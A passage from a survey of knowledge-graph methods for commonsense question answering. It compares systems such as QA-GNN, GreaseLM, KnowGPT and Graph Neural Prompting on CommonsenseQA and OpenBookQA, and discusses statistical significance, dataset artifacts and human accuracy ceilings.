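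*CORN* (Guan, Cao and colleagues, 2022) also used attention in both directions, in three layers added on top of RoBERTa-large. It replaced the single context node with two, a question-aware node linked to the question's concepts and an answer-aware node linked to the answer option's concepts. CORN reached 74.43% on CommonsenseQA and 71.30% on OpenBookQA, where QA-GNN scored 67.80% with the same language model and no science facts. On OpenBookQA, removing the two-way attention lowered accuracy by 1.6 points (about eight questions), and removing the two special nodes lowered it by 1.1 points (about six questions). Guan and colleagues did not report these tests for CommonsenseQA.

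They did test how much of the graph each dataset needs:

| Concepts in the subgraph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Matched concepts only | 74.43% | 69.27% |
| Matched concepts and their neighbours | 72.66% | 71.30% |
| Concepts on paths of up to two hops | 71.77% | 68.30% |

On CommonsenseQA, CORN did best when given no concepts between those in the question and those in the answer options, so its best version could not use a path such as *adult* to *work* to *office*. Guan and colleagues attribute this result to how the dataset was built, with four of the five options directly linked to the question concept. On OpenBookQA, adding neighbours helped but adding two-hop paths did not.

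### New links, compared options and parsed questions

Other systems kept the joint graph but changed what it connects. DRGN, introduced in Zheng and Kordjamshidi's (2022) *Dynamic Relevance Graph Network for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering*, multiplies the vectors of each pair of nodes at every layer to get a relevance value, which it uses to pass information between them even where ConceptNet has no link. In the paper's example, the question is where a student who often practises guitar spends a free period. The subgraph lacks a link from *guitar* to *playing instrument*, but DRGN makes up for the missing link and chooses "music room".

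They tested the system on the development questions as they added each part. Accuracy was 69.6% with no graph, 72.6% with the subgraph, 73.7% with relations, 74.9% with a question node and 78.2% with the new links. The new links added the most, 3.3 points. The total gain of 8.6 points is probably an overestimate, because Yasunaga and colleagues got 73.07% from RoBERTa-large with no graph on the same questions. The paper gives two test scores for the full system, 74.0% in one place and 75.0% in another.

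None of these systems compares the options before the final formula, which Lin and colleagues had listed as a weakness of KagNet. *ACENet* (Hao, Xie and Zhang, 2022) addresses this by connecting the options' context nodes. After each graph layer, the node for "office" can attend to the nodes for "classroom" and "desk drawer", and its next messages can reflect the comparison. This raised accuracy on the development questions from 76.33% to 77.56%, or about 15 questions. Comparing the options' text vectors before the graph network starts gave only 76.67%. With extra attention to links and nodes, the full system reached 78.54% on the development questions and 74.72% on the test questions. The test score is 0.5 points above GreaseLM's, which is less than the 0.7-point variation between ACENet's runs. Comparing options may help with questions like the glue-stick one, where all three places are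 plausible. It might also help the system spot the option that a person wrote without using ConceptNet.

The context node represents the question as one vector, with no record of who does what. Lim, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *I Know What You Asked*, had already tried adding this information to the graph. They used a parser that turns a sentence into a graph of its meaning, in a format called Abstract Meaning Representation. For "Where do adults use glue sticks?", this graph should mark adults as the users and glue sticks as what they use. The system attaches ConceptNet links to the concepts in these two roles but not to the verb, because a verb's ConceptNet entry often covers too many senses.

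With BERT-base, accuracy on the in-house test questions was 51.59% with no graph, 52.78% with the parsed question alone and 53.10% with ConceptNet alone. The combined graph reached 53.58%, about six questions more than ConceptNet alone. Attaching ConceptNet links to every concept in the parse, including the verbs, gave 52.94%, so the gain depends on selecting which concepts to link. The combined graph improved on the plain language model by 3.3 points with XLNet-base but only 0.7 with ELECTRA-base, the strongest of the four models tested.

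The parser can also drop a question's key word. For "What can help you with an illness?", it returned a graph with no *illness* in it, which left the system with little to look up.

### Does joint encoding amount to structured reasoning?

Yasunaga and colleagues conclude that QA-GNN can perform structured reasoning, such as handling negation correctly or adapting when one concept in a question replaces another. Zhang and colleagues describe GreaseLM's graph layers as simulating reasoning over the graph's knowledge. Read strictly, these claims mean that each model's answer depends on which concepts are linked, by which relations, and on what follows from combining the links.

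Cutting the context node's links provides little evidence about this stricter claim. It shows that letting the text and graph vectors influence each other helps, but they could do so without using what the relations mean. The same is true of removing GreaseLM's exchange. Cutting QA-GNN's links does bear on the narrower claim about wording, because it reduced the model's gain on negated questions from 4.6 points to 0.9.

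Removing the relations is a more direct test. QA-GNN kept 2.54 points of its 3.47-point gain without them, so nearly three quarters of the gain doesn't require knowing whether a link is AtLocation or Antonym. The full system may still use relations, since a network trained without them may learn to rely on something else. In DRGN, adding relations contributed 1.1 points, a third of what the new links contributed. Those links have no relation labels and come from similarities between a language model's vectors.

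QA-GNN's accuracy rose by about a point between three rounds of message passing and five. The gain may come from combining facts over several hops, but extra rounds also let the text vector travel further through the graph and back. CORN got its best result on CommonsenseQA with no intermediate concepts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that accuracy there depends on multi-hop paths.

Zhang and colleagues also counted the prepositional phrases in each question as a rough measure of how many conditions it sets. GreaseLM beat RoBERTa-large at every count, but it scored 75.7% on questions with no such phrases and 84.7% on the 59 questions with four, so the count doesn't seem to measure difficulty. On 167 questions with hedging words such as "sometimes", GreaseLM scored 78.4% and QA-GNN 76.0%, a difference of four questions. The paper also shows one question containing the word "unlikely",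 where GreaseLM's attention to *bug* rises in the middle layers and then falls. This pattern fits a careful reading of the question, but it is a single example and doesn't show that the answer depended on the change in attention.

The much simpler network in *GNN is a Counter?* gives a reason to doubt that mixing text and graph is necessary. It computes one number from the text and another from the types of links in the graph, and adds them. The text vector never enters the graph, yet the network scored 74.48% on the in-house test questions, slightly above both QA-GNN and GreaseLM.

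The QA-GNN and GreaseLM ablations remove parts of the network but leave the facts in the graph unchanged. A more decisive test would keep the context node and its links but shuffle the ConceptNet relations, or replace the ConceptNet links with random ones. If accuracy did not drop, the gain would come from the extra network and how it processes the text.

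## Giving paths to large language models as text or learned vectors

QA-GNN and GreaseLM work only if a program can read and change the vectors inside the language model. This is possible with RoBERTa-large, which anyone can download, but not with models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, whose owners only let customers send and receive text. Larger open models are harder to train. The largest version of Google's Flan-T5 has 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), about 30 times as many as RoBERTa-large, and training all of them together with a graph encoder takes a great deal of computing power.

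Researchers give paths to large language models in two main ways. Some write the retrieved paths into the prompt as text. Others freeze the language model and train only a small graph encoder, whose output goes into the model's input as vectors. A few use the graph only before the test. For example, *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) turns graph facts into multiple-choice practice questions for a model that later answers CommonsenseQA questions from the text alone.

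### Writing triples as sentences

A template is a sentence with two gaps, one for each concept in a triple. The templates in *CASE* (2023) include "A is related to B" and "A is used for B". With these, (car, RelatedTo, traffic) becomes "car is related to traffic" and (office, UsedFor, work) becomes "office is used for work". For a longer path, a program fills in one template per link.

Templates can change a triple's meaning or produce clumsy English. The *CASE* template for AtLocation is "A is a location for B", so a triple with *glue stick* first and *office* second becomes "glue stick is a location for office", the reverse of what ConceptNet records. The template in *Why Do Masked Neural Language Models Still Need Common Sense Knowledge?* (2019) keeps the meaning but gives clumsy English: "Something you find at office is glue stick." *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*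 (2019) describes a program that repairs some of the grammar first, such as by adding articles and changing "two leg" to "two legs". Templates can also erase distinctions between relations, as when Ling and colleagues use a single template for Antonym and DistinctFrom.

Without any paths, a prompt for the glue-stick question could be:

> Where do adults use glue sticks? A) classroom B) office C) desk drawer. Answer with one letter.

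With retrieved paths, it could be:

> Facts: You can find a glue stick in a classroom. You can find a glue stick in an office. You can find a glue stick in a desk drawer. An adult can work. An office is used for work.
>
> Where do adults use glue sticks? A) classroom B) office C) desk drawer. Answer with one letter.

The first three facts support all three options equally. The last two come from the path linking *adult* to *office* through *work*, and they help only if the model combines them. Both prompts list all the options, so the model can compare them directly, which KagNet could not do.

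### DEKCOR: one triple and two definitions

An early system of this kind adds very little text. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*, present DEKCOR, which fine-tunes the language model ALBERT and scores each option separately. The input for one option contains:

1. the question and the option
2. the question concept and its definition from Wiktionary
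3. the option's concept and its definition
4. one ConceptNet triple.

If ConceptNet has a direct link from the question concept to the option, DEKCOR uses that triple. Otherwise it collects all *N* triples that contain the option's concept and picks the one with the highest score,

score = *w* × *N* / *N*ᵣ

where *w* is the weight that ConceptNet gives the triple and *N*ᵣ is the number of collected triples with the same relation. If an option has 20 triples, of which ten are AtLocation and two are PartOf, the second factor is 2 for AtLocation and 10 for PartOf. The formula therefore favours rare relations.

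Xu and colleagues tested each addition on the development questions. All the OpenBookQA versions also had five retrieved science facts.

| Added to ALBERT | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.9% | 80.0% |
| Triple | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Definitions | 80.3% | 81.8% |
| Triple and definitions | 84.7% | 82.2% |

Adding the triple to a model that already had the definitions raised accuracy by 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA, or about 54 questions, but by only 0.4 on OpenBookQA, or two questions. This may be because CommonsenseQA's human-written option often has no ConceptNet link to the question concept, so its triple often won't mention that concept. ALBERT could learn to reject that option from this difference alone. Xu and colleagues did not test whether it did.

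### KnowGPT: learning which paths and prompts to use

KnowGPT (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which was tested with GPT-3.5, sends the language model only text. It trains two small programs outside the model, one to search for paths and the other to choose how to present them.

The path search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. It starts at a concept in the question and has a concept in an answer option as its target. At each step, a small network takes the vector of the current concept and the difference between that vector and the target's, and picks a neighbour to move to. The finished path earns three rewards:

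- +1 if it reaches the target within a fixed number of steps, and −1 if it doesn't
- the average similarity between the question's vector and the path's vector after each step
- 1 divided by the number of links, so that shorter paths earn more.

The path from *adult* through *work* to *office* would receive 1 for reaching *office* and 0.5 for its length. A two-link path from *adult* to *classroom* would receive the same, since the first and third rewards do not depend on which option is right.

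Some concepts have so few links that this search finds nothing useful. KnowGPT can instead retrieve a two-hop subgraph, as QA-GNN does.

It can write the result in three formats: as bare triples, as sentences, or as a short description of the graph around its central concept, which the language model writes itself. With two ways to retrieve and three to write, there are six combinations. KnowGPT chooses among them with a multi-armed bandit, a method named after a gambler who has to work out which slot machine pays best. For a question with vector **c**, each combination gets the score

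**c** · α + γ √( **c** (*C*ᵀ*C* + λ*I*)⁻¹ **c**ᵀ )

*C* holds the vectors of the earlier questions on which KnowGPT tried this combination. α comes from a regression that predicts whether the model answered those questions correctly, so the first term estimates how well the combination will do on questions like this one. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as KnowGPT tries the combination on more questions like this one. λ and γ are constants, and *I* is the identity matrix.

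Suppose for simplicity that every question vector is the number 1 and that λ and γ are also 1. A combination with six right answers in nine tries has an estimate of 6 / (9 + 1) = 0.60 and a bonus of 1/√10 = 0.32, or 0.92 in total. A combination with one right answer in one try has an estimate of 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.50 and a bonus of 1/√2 = 0.71, or 1.21 in total. KnowGPT would use the second combination next because it has been tried less often, which gives it a larger bonus and a higher total.

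| System | CommonsenseQA (in-house test) | OpenBookQA (test) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no graph | 52.0% | 48.2% |
| GPT-3.5, no graph | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4, no graph | 78.6% | 91.0% |
| GPT-3.5, two-hop subgraph as sentences | 73.9% | 86.5% |
| GPT-3.5, learned paths as sentences | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| GPT-3.5, full KnowGPT | 81.8% | 92.4% |

The full system raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 10.8 points on CommonsenseQA and 32.4 points on OpenBookQA, to slightly above that of GPT-4 without a graph. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-3 or GPT-4 with the graph, so the table doesn't show whether those models would have gained as much.

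The learned search accounts for most of the gain on CommonsenseQA, where it beat the two-hop subgraph by 6.1 points. Format also mattered, as learned paths scored 76.9% when given as bare triples and 80.0% as sentences. The two-hop subgraph scored 70.1% as bare triples, slightly below GPT-3.5 alone.

These gains probably overstate what ConceptNet's facts contributed. KnowGPT trained its search and bandit on example questions, while GPT-3.5 alone had no examples, so the comparison is uneven. GPT-3.5's 60.0% on OpenBookQA also looks low. Llama 3, a much smaller 8-billion-parameter open model, scored 73.0% there, although the two models were about equal on CommonsenseQA. When QA-GNN gave RoBERTa-large a ConceptNet subgraph without science facts, accuracy on OpenBookQA rose by only about three points. Some of KnowGPT's 32.4-point gain on OpenBookQA may come from correcting a problem with how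 GPT-3.5 handled the plain prompt.

Zhang and colleagues also report that different formats suit different questions. On CommonsenseQA questions that need several connected facts at once, graph descriptions scored 78.95%, compared with 47.39% for sentences. On simple questions, triples did best, with 94.12%. All the percentages in this test match whole numbers of right answers out of 34 simple questions, 47 multi-hop questions and 19 of the most complex kind, which suggests a sample of 100. If so, the model answered 15 of the 19 most complex questions correctly with graph descriptions and nine with sentences.

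### Graph Neural Prompting: a graph as a vector in the input

A language model begins by turning every token of its input into a vector. A program with access to the model can add extra vectors at this point that correspond to no word. Such vectors are called a soft prompt. In the simplest version, prompt tuning, training finds one set of vectors that improves the answers across a whole dataset. Graph Neural Prompting (GNP), from Tian, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Prompting with Large Language Models*, computes a new soft prompt for each question:

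1. It matches the concepts in the question and an option, and retrieves them with their neighbours up to two hops away.
2. A graph encoder passes messages between linked concepts and produces a vector for each one.
3. An attention layer compares these concept vectors, *G*, with the vectors of the words in the question and options, *T*, and computes softmax(*G* *T*ᵀ / √*d*) *T*, where *d* is the length of the vectors.
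4. GNP averages the results into a single vector.
5. A projector, which is another small network, converts this vector to the length of the language model's own word vectors.
6. The program puts the result in front of the word vectors, and the language model answers as usual.

For the glue-stick question, the input would be the learned vectors followed by the ordinary vectors for "Where do adults use glue sticks?" and the options. It would contain no words about offices and work beyond those already in the question.

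In step 3, the concept vectors appear only inside the softmax, which produces the weights the layer uses to average the word vectors. As the formula stands, the graph can therefore change only how much each word in the question and options contributes to each output.

Training measures the error in the language model's answer and passes it back through the model's layers without changing them. Only the graph encoder, the attention layers and the projector change. They also train on a second task, in which the program hides some links in the subgraph and the encoder has to score them above random links. The total quantity to minimise is

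−log *p*(right answer) + λ × (error on hidden links).

Tian and colleagues tested GNP with two sizes of Flan-T5 on OpenBookQA and on RiddleSense, a set of riddles that need commonsense.

| Added to frozen Flan-T5 | OpenBookQA, 3 billion parameters | OpenBookQA, 11 billion | RiddleSense, 3 billion | RiddleSense, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% | 76.8% | 53.7% | 61.4% |
| One-hop triples as text | 60.0% | 60.0% | 41.4% | 47.7% |
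| Learned prompt, no graph | 72.2% | 78.8% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| GNP | 79.8% | 87.2% | 66.9% | 71.0% |

GNP beat the learned prompt without a graph by 7.6 and 8.4 points on OpenBookQA. On two other commonsense datasets, the gains were only 0.7 to 3.4 points. They also shrank when the language model itself was trained. With LoRA, which trains a small set of parameters added to the model, the 11-billion-parameter version scored 88.6% on OpenBookQA without the graph and 89.6% with GNP, a difference of five questions.

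Relation labels contributed little in GNP, whose standard encoder does not use them when it passes messages. When Tian and colleagues replaced it with an encoder that does, accuracy on OpenBookQA fell from 79.8% to 79.0% with the smaller model and from 87.2% to 85.2% with the larger one.

### Letting the question guide the encoder

GNP brings in the question only after the graph encoder has finished. While messages pass between concepts, the encoder gives the same weights to the links around *office* whether the question is about glue sticks or about rent. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Question-Aware Knowledge Graph Prompting for Enhancing Large Language Models*, change this with a method they call QAP. When concept *i* collects messages, the raw weight of neighbour *j* is

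(1 − 2γ) *n*ᵢⱼ + γ *h*ᵢ + γ *t*ⱼ

where *n*ᵢⱼ measures how well the two concepts match, *h*ᵢ how well *i* matches the question, and *t*ⱼ how well *j* does. The number γ, between 0 and 0.5, sets how much the question counts. A softmax over the neighbours of *i* turns the raw weights into final ones. Since *h*ᵢ is the same for every neighbour, it cancels out, and the question affects the weights only through *t*ⱼ.

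Suppose *office* has the neighbours *building* and *work*, with invented values of 2 and 1 for *n*. Without the question, *building* gets 73% of the weight. If γ is 0.3 and *t* is 0 for *building* and 3 for *work*, the raw weights become 0.8 and 1.3, and *work* gets 62%.

QAP's second change is that its attention layer compares each option's subgraph with the text of every option, not just its own, and produces one vector per option. This is meant to make up for gaps in the graph. If ConceptNet records what lions eat but not what tigers eat, the similarity between the two could help the model with the tiger option. QAP trains only on the right answers, with no hidden links, and the language model again stays frozen.

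The OpenBookQA results below are averages over five runs.

| Frozen model | Alone | Triples as text | Learned prompt, no graph | GNP | QAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 73.4% | 72.7% | 74.9% | 76.1% | 81.6% |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 80.1% | 77.6% | 84.4% | 85.0% | 87.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 57.3% | 52.7% | 27.2% | 56.9% | 67.5% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 51.0% | 52.0% | 28.9% | 58.7% | 66.3% |

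QAP did best with every model, on RiddleSense too. But GNP did much worse here than in its own paper. Its advantage over a learned prompt without a graph was 1.2 points instead of 7.6 with the smaller Flan-T5, and 0.7 instead of 8.4 with the larger, so the size of its gain depends heavily on who ran the test and how.

Removing the question from QAP's encoder lowered accuracy from 81.6% to 75.6% with the smaller Flan-T5 and from 87.7% to 84.4% with the larger. Also removing the comparison across options lowered accuracy to 72.4% and 81.3%, which is worse than a learned prompt with no graph. So QAP's advantage depends on the parts that process the question and options. Liu and colleagues did not test QAP with those parts but without the graph, so some of the gain could come from a trained network that compares the options' text, with ConceptNet adding little.

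### How the two forms compare

| | Paths as text | Paths as vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | sending text to the model | the model's input vectors, and its internal layers during training |
| What training changes | nothing, or small programs that choose paths and formats | graph encoder, attention layers and projector |
| Added length | grows with the number of facts | a few vectors |
| Can a person read it? | yes | no |

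Giving paths as text can make prompts longer and more expensive. On a set of medical questions, KnowGPT's prompts averaged 348 tokens, compared with 98 without the graph, and the cost of the test rose from $1.87 to $6.64. GPT-4 without a graph cost far more, at $29.77. A soft prompt adds almost nothing to the input, but training one requires running the whole language model forwards and backwards over the training questions, even though the model itself doesn't change.

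The measured gains don't show whether text or vectors work better. On OpenBookQA, KnowGPT gained 32.4 points with GPT-3.5, while GNP gained about 10 points with a different model, Flan-T5. Both vector papers found that giving triples as text often lowered accuracy, but their text baselines picked triples with simple ranking rules, whereas KnowGPT trained its search. Neither vector paper compares its vectors with a trained text method on the same model.

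### Newer work, and what it was tested on

Some recent systems let the language model search the graph. In *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025), a model explores a graph step by step with no fine-tuning. On CoLoTa, whose questions combine commonsense with facts about obscure people and things, this was more accurate than prompting the model to reason step by step without a graph.

The wording of the facts may matter less than KnowGPT's results suggest. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) varied the syntax and order of the triples in prompts for six large language models, and neither affected the answers. The answers depended heavily on whether the prompt contained the triples that lead to the answer. The study's two benchmarks contain questions about facts in a knowledge graph, where the answer is a node at the end of a chain. In commonsense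 questions, several options usually have such a chain.

*Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) combines the two forms. A small open model receives the graph as a soft prompt and writes what it has learned from the graph as text, which is then given to a closed model. The method therefore doesn't need access to the closed model's internals. The task is again answering factual questions, over graphs with missing links.

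*SmoGVLM* focuses mainly on small models that answer questions about images. It puts up to 200 ConceptNet vectors in the model's input and, unlike GNP, also trains the language model. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, adding the graph raised accuracy from 62.7% to 75.3% with 1.3 billion parameters, from 69.4% to 86.9% with 7 billion, and from 87.1% to 88.0% with 13 billion. On A-OKVQA, which is closer to everyday commonsense, the gains were only 0.3 points with the smallest model and 0.2 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

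The most direct test of what graph vectors contain is in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied G-Retriever, a system that gives the model a subgraph both as text and as one learned vector, on three benchmarks with questions about arguments, scenes in images and facts in a knowledge graph. The vectors for different questions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.985, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. This casts doubt on how much the vectors encode about each question's subgraph.

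They then trained a constant vector, with no graph input, and passed it through the same projector. It matched or slightly beat the graph vector on all three benchmarks (71.3% against 70.3% on the factual questions, for example). Removing the text of the subgraph lowered scores by 19 to 51 points. The model was therefore getting the graph's facts from the text, while the vector worked as a general-purpose soft prompt.

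GNP and QAP may not have the same fault, since both mix the question's words into their vectors. But their main control, ordinary prompt tuning without a graph, looks weak, because Di Francesco and colleagues found that it did worse than the constant vector with a projector. Part of GNP's and QAP's advantage over that baseline could come from the projector rather than the graph.

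## How much accuracy the graph adds

To measure what a graph adds, researchers have to compare a system with its matched baseline. Both need the same amount of tuning, because trying more settings on the development questions tends to raise accuracy whether or not the graph helps. Both also need several training runs with different random seeds (numbers that set the program's random choices), because accuracy can vary by a point or more between runs.

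Feng and colleagues nearly meet these conditions. They chose the best learning rate (which sets how much each training step changes a model) for the language model alone, kept it when they added a graph encoder, and then tried four learning rates for the encoder. They report averages over four runs.

Yasunaga and colleagues tried more training settings for QA-GNN, with four batch sizes, five learning rates for the language model and four for the graph network. But their figures for RoBERTa-large alone are identical to Feng and colleagues', including the spread between runs, so they almost certainly reused the earlier results. *VisKG-LM* (Peng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same figure. Many of the gains reported since 2020 therefore depend on one baseline, and other researchers might have measured a different value, as Zheng and Kordjamshidi did.

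### Gains on RoBERTa-large

These are the results on the in-house test questions of CommonsenseQA. The ± figures are standard deviations between training runs.

| Added to RoBERTa-large | Accuracy | Gain in points | Gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.69% ± 0.56 | | |
| R-GCN | 68.41% ± 0.66 | −0.28 | −3 |
| KagNet | 69.01% ± 0.76 | +0.32 | +4 |
| Relation network, one hop | 69.08% ± 0.21 | +0.39 | +5 |
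| Relation network, two hops | 69.59% ± 3.80 | +0.90 | +11 |
| MHGRN | 71.11% ± 0.81 | +2.42 | +30 |
| QA-GNN | 73.41% ± 0.92 | +4.72 | +59 |

The first four graph encoders add almost no accuracy, although they use the same graph as MHGRN. A system needs the right network to benefit from ConceptNet.

### Which differences are larger than chance

A different set of 1,241 test questions would give a somewhat different score, even for the same trained model. For a model with accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the standard error is

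√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ) = √( 0.7 × 0.3 / 1,241 ) ≈ 1.3 points.

About 95% of the time, the score would fall within two standard errors, or roughly 2.5 points, of the model's true accuracy.

Comparing two systems on the same *n* questions is more precise, because a hard question is hard for both. The standard error of the difference is about √(*d* / *n*), where *d* is the share of questions that exactly one system gets right. If *d* is 10%, a gain has to exceed about 1.8 points to be distinguishable from chance at the 95% level, and if *d* is 20%, about 2.5 points. Accuracy figures alone don't reveal *d*. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, *d* would be about 41% here and the threshold would be 3.6 points. Variation between training runs raises the threshold a little.

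QA-GNN's 4.7-point gain passes the strictest of these thresholds. MHGRN's 2.4-point gain is borderline, as is QA-GNN's 2.3-point lead over MHGRN. KagNet and the relation networks gain far too little to pass any of them. The later systems (GreaseLM, JointLK, CORN, ACENet and the counting network in *GNN is a Counter?*) all scored between 74.2% and 74.7%, at most about 1.3 points above QA-GNN, so this test can't rank them.

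The measured difference between two systems can depend heavily on which questions are used. VisKG-LM prints the retrieved paths as an image, converts the image to vectors with a frozen document-reading model, and uses the vectors in RoBERTa-large's final layer. Peng and colleagues compared it with RoBERTa-large reading the same paths as text. VisKG-LM led by 4.2 points on the in-house test questions (75.2% to 71.0%) but by 0.5 points on the development questions (78.1% to 77.6%). These scores are averages over nine runs, so random seeds probably explain little of the difference between the two gaps.

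### The shared-source objection

Even a gain well outside the sampling error can be weak evidence of better reasoning. Tel-Aviv University warns that a system with ConceptNet may be able to filter out the one answer option that a worker wrote freely for each CommonsenseQA question.

By a rough calculation, this filter could raise RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the in-house test from 68.7% to 74.5%. RoBERTa-large alone gets 31.3% of the questions wrong. Suppose its mistakes fall evenly on the four wrong options, or 7.8% on each. A system that always recognised the human-written option could rule it out. If it then chose among the other four in the same proportions as RoBERTa-large, its accuracy would be 68.7 / 92.2 = 74.5%.

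That is nearly the same as the scores of GreaseLM, JointLK, CORN and the counting network. The match may be a coincidence, since some human-written options are also linked to the question concept, and RoBERTa-large may rarely choose the human-written option anyway. But filtering could in principle account for the whole gain.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the wrong options. When Talmor and colleagues replaced them with random ConceptNet concepts, BERT-large's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. With random wrong options, a model can answer most questions by ruling out the options unrelated to the question.

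OpenBookQA provides a check because it wasn't built from ConceptNet. The right-hand column below shows results for AristoRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa-large that also receives science facts as text for each question.

| Added to the language model | RoBERTa-large | AristoRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.80% ± 2.37 | 78.40% ± 1.64 |
| R-GCN | 62.45% ± 1.57 | 74.60% ± 2.53 |
| Relation network, two hops | 65.20% ± 1.18 | 75.35% ± 1.39 |
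| MHGRN | 66.85% ± 1.19 | 80.6% |
| QA-GNN | 67.80% ± 2.75 | 82.77% ± 1.56 |

With 500 test questions, the threshold for a real difference is 2.8 points if *d* is 10% and 3.9 if it is 20%. MHGRN's gains of 2.1 and 2.2 points are below both thresholds. QA-GNN's gain is between them with RoBERTa-large (3.0 points) and above both with AristoRoBERTa (4.4). GreaseLM, at 84.8%, gained 6.4 points over AristoRoBERTa.

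The best systems gain some accuracy on a dataset where the filter is not available, which counts against the strongest version of the objection. But the evidence is weaker than those gains suggest. R-GCN and the relation network lowered AristoRoBERTa's accuracy by three to four points. In Feng and colleagues' own comparison, MHGRN raised AristoRoBERTa's test accuracy but lowered its accuracy on the development questions from 79.2% to 78.6%. A gain on OpenBookQA may also come from the extra network rather than the facts in the graph.

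### Does a stronger language model gain less?

Feng and colleagues added the same graph encoders to three language models, so theirs is one of the few like-for-like comparisons. The figures are for the in-house test questions of CommonsenseQA.

| Language model | No graph | R-GCN | Relation network, one hop | MHGRN | MHGRN's gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 53.47% | 54.50% | 56.20% | 57.23% | 3.8 points | 8% |
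| BERT-large | 55.39% | 57.13% | 58.46% | 60.59% | 5.2 points | 12% |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.69% | 68.41% | 69.08% | 71.11% | 2.4 points | 8% |

With RoBERTa-large, the strongest of the three models, MHGRN's gain is about half what it was with BERT-large, and the gains from the simpler encoders nearly disappear. But RoBERTa-large also makes fewer mistakes, and MHGRN reduces them by about the same proportion as it does for BERT-base. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

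MHGRN's concept vectors come from BERT-large, so adding the graph to BERT-base also adds the output of a larger language model. Part of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from BERT-large rather than ConceptNet.

Making the language model bigger helped more than adding a graph. On the official CommonsenseQA test, RoBERTa-large scored 72.1%, QA-GNN 76.1%, and UnifiedQA, which has 11 billion parameters and no graph, 79.1%. UnifiedQA is about 30 times the size of QA-GNN, but it also had more training data, so size alone may not explain the difference. On OpenBookQA, where all three systems used the science facts, UnifiedQA scored 87.2%, T5 with 3 billion parameters 83.2% and QA-GNN 82.8%. More training questions might have had a similar effect, since Talmor and colleagues estimated that BERT-large would reach roughly 75% on CommonsenseQA with 100,000 of them.

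The cleanest comparison for today's larger models comes from medicine. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered alone and then with facts from PrimeKG, a public biomedical graph. GPT-4.1 wrote the graph queries for all four, so only the answering model varied. Of these queries, 82% returned results.

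| Model | Alone | With graph queries | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 71.3% | 72.7% | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 82.0% | −0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 92.0% | −0.7 |

None of these changes is larger than the sampling error, which is several points with 150 to 200 questions. The graph often returned correct facts, but the models seem to have known them already. In an early trial with eight questions, the weakest model gained 25 points and the strongest lost 12.5, but this pattern did not appear in the larger test.

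The graph also added far less accuracy to the largest version of SmoGVLM than to the smaller ones, and Graph Neural Prompting added far less once Tian and colleagues trained the language model as well. These gains usually shrink as the model improves, though not always smoothly.

### Current scores and the benchmark's ceiling

By 2023, large models without a graph had caught up with the best systems that used outside knowledge. HyperAI's *Common Sense Reasoning On Commonsenseqa*, a list of published scores, gives 90.4% for Google's PaLM 2, 92.54% for GPT-4o and 91.2% for KEAR, which draws on external knowledge. The list may mix scores on development and test questions, so small differences mean little.

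There are few CommonsenseQA scores for newer models, apparently because laboratories have mostly stopped reporting them. In May 2026, the tracking site LLM Stats listed only one, 70.4% for Mistral NeMo Instruct. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) describe recent models as near-ideal on benchmarks about general concepts, among which they include CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA, GPT-4 had already scored 91.0% without a graph in KnowGPT's tests, about one point below Mihaylov and colleagues' estimate for people.

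Scores this high are hard to interpret because people don't reach 100% either. Talmor and colleagues measured human accuracy on CommonsenseQA at 88.9%, but they used only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about six points either way. Some of the remaining 11% comes from doubtful answers in the dataset rather than human mistakes.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, looked into this with 125 of CommonsenseQA's development questions:

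1. Five people rated each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and nobody rated more than one option of the same question.
2. Other annotators saw the whole question and picked the best option. Each question got five votes, or ten if there was no clear winner.
3. Palta and colleagues compared both results with the official answer.

For 28 questions (22.4%), the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. On inspection, most of these questions were ambiguous or had an option that didn't fit the question's wording. Their official answers aren't necessarily wrong, since annotators who saw all the options together still chose the official answer for about 70% of these questions. Across the whole sample, annotators agreed with the official answer 87.4% of the time, close to Talmor and colleagues' figure. All the annotators were in the United States, so the study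 doesn't show how people elsewhere would answer.

| | Doubtful questions | Other questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 92.6% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 59.3% | 92.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of nine language models | 63.4% | 82.8% | 78.3% |

By early 2024, GPT-4 had matched people on the clear questions but still trailed them on the doubtful ones. The percentages suggest that this comparison included only 27 doubtful questions, so GPT-4 trailed by about three questions.

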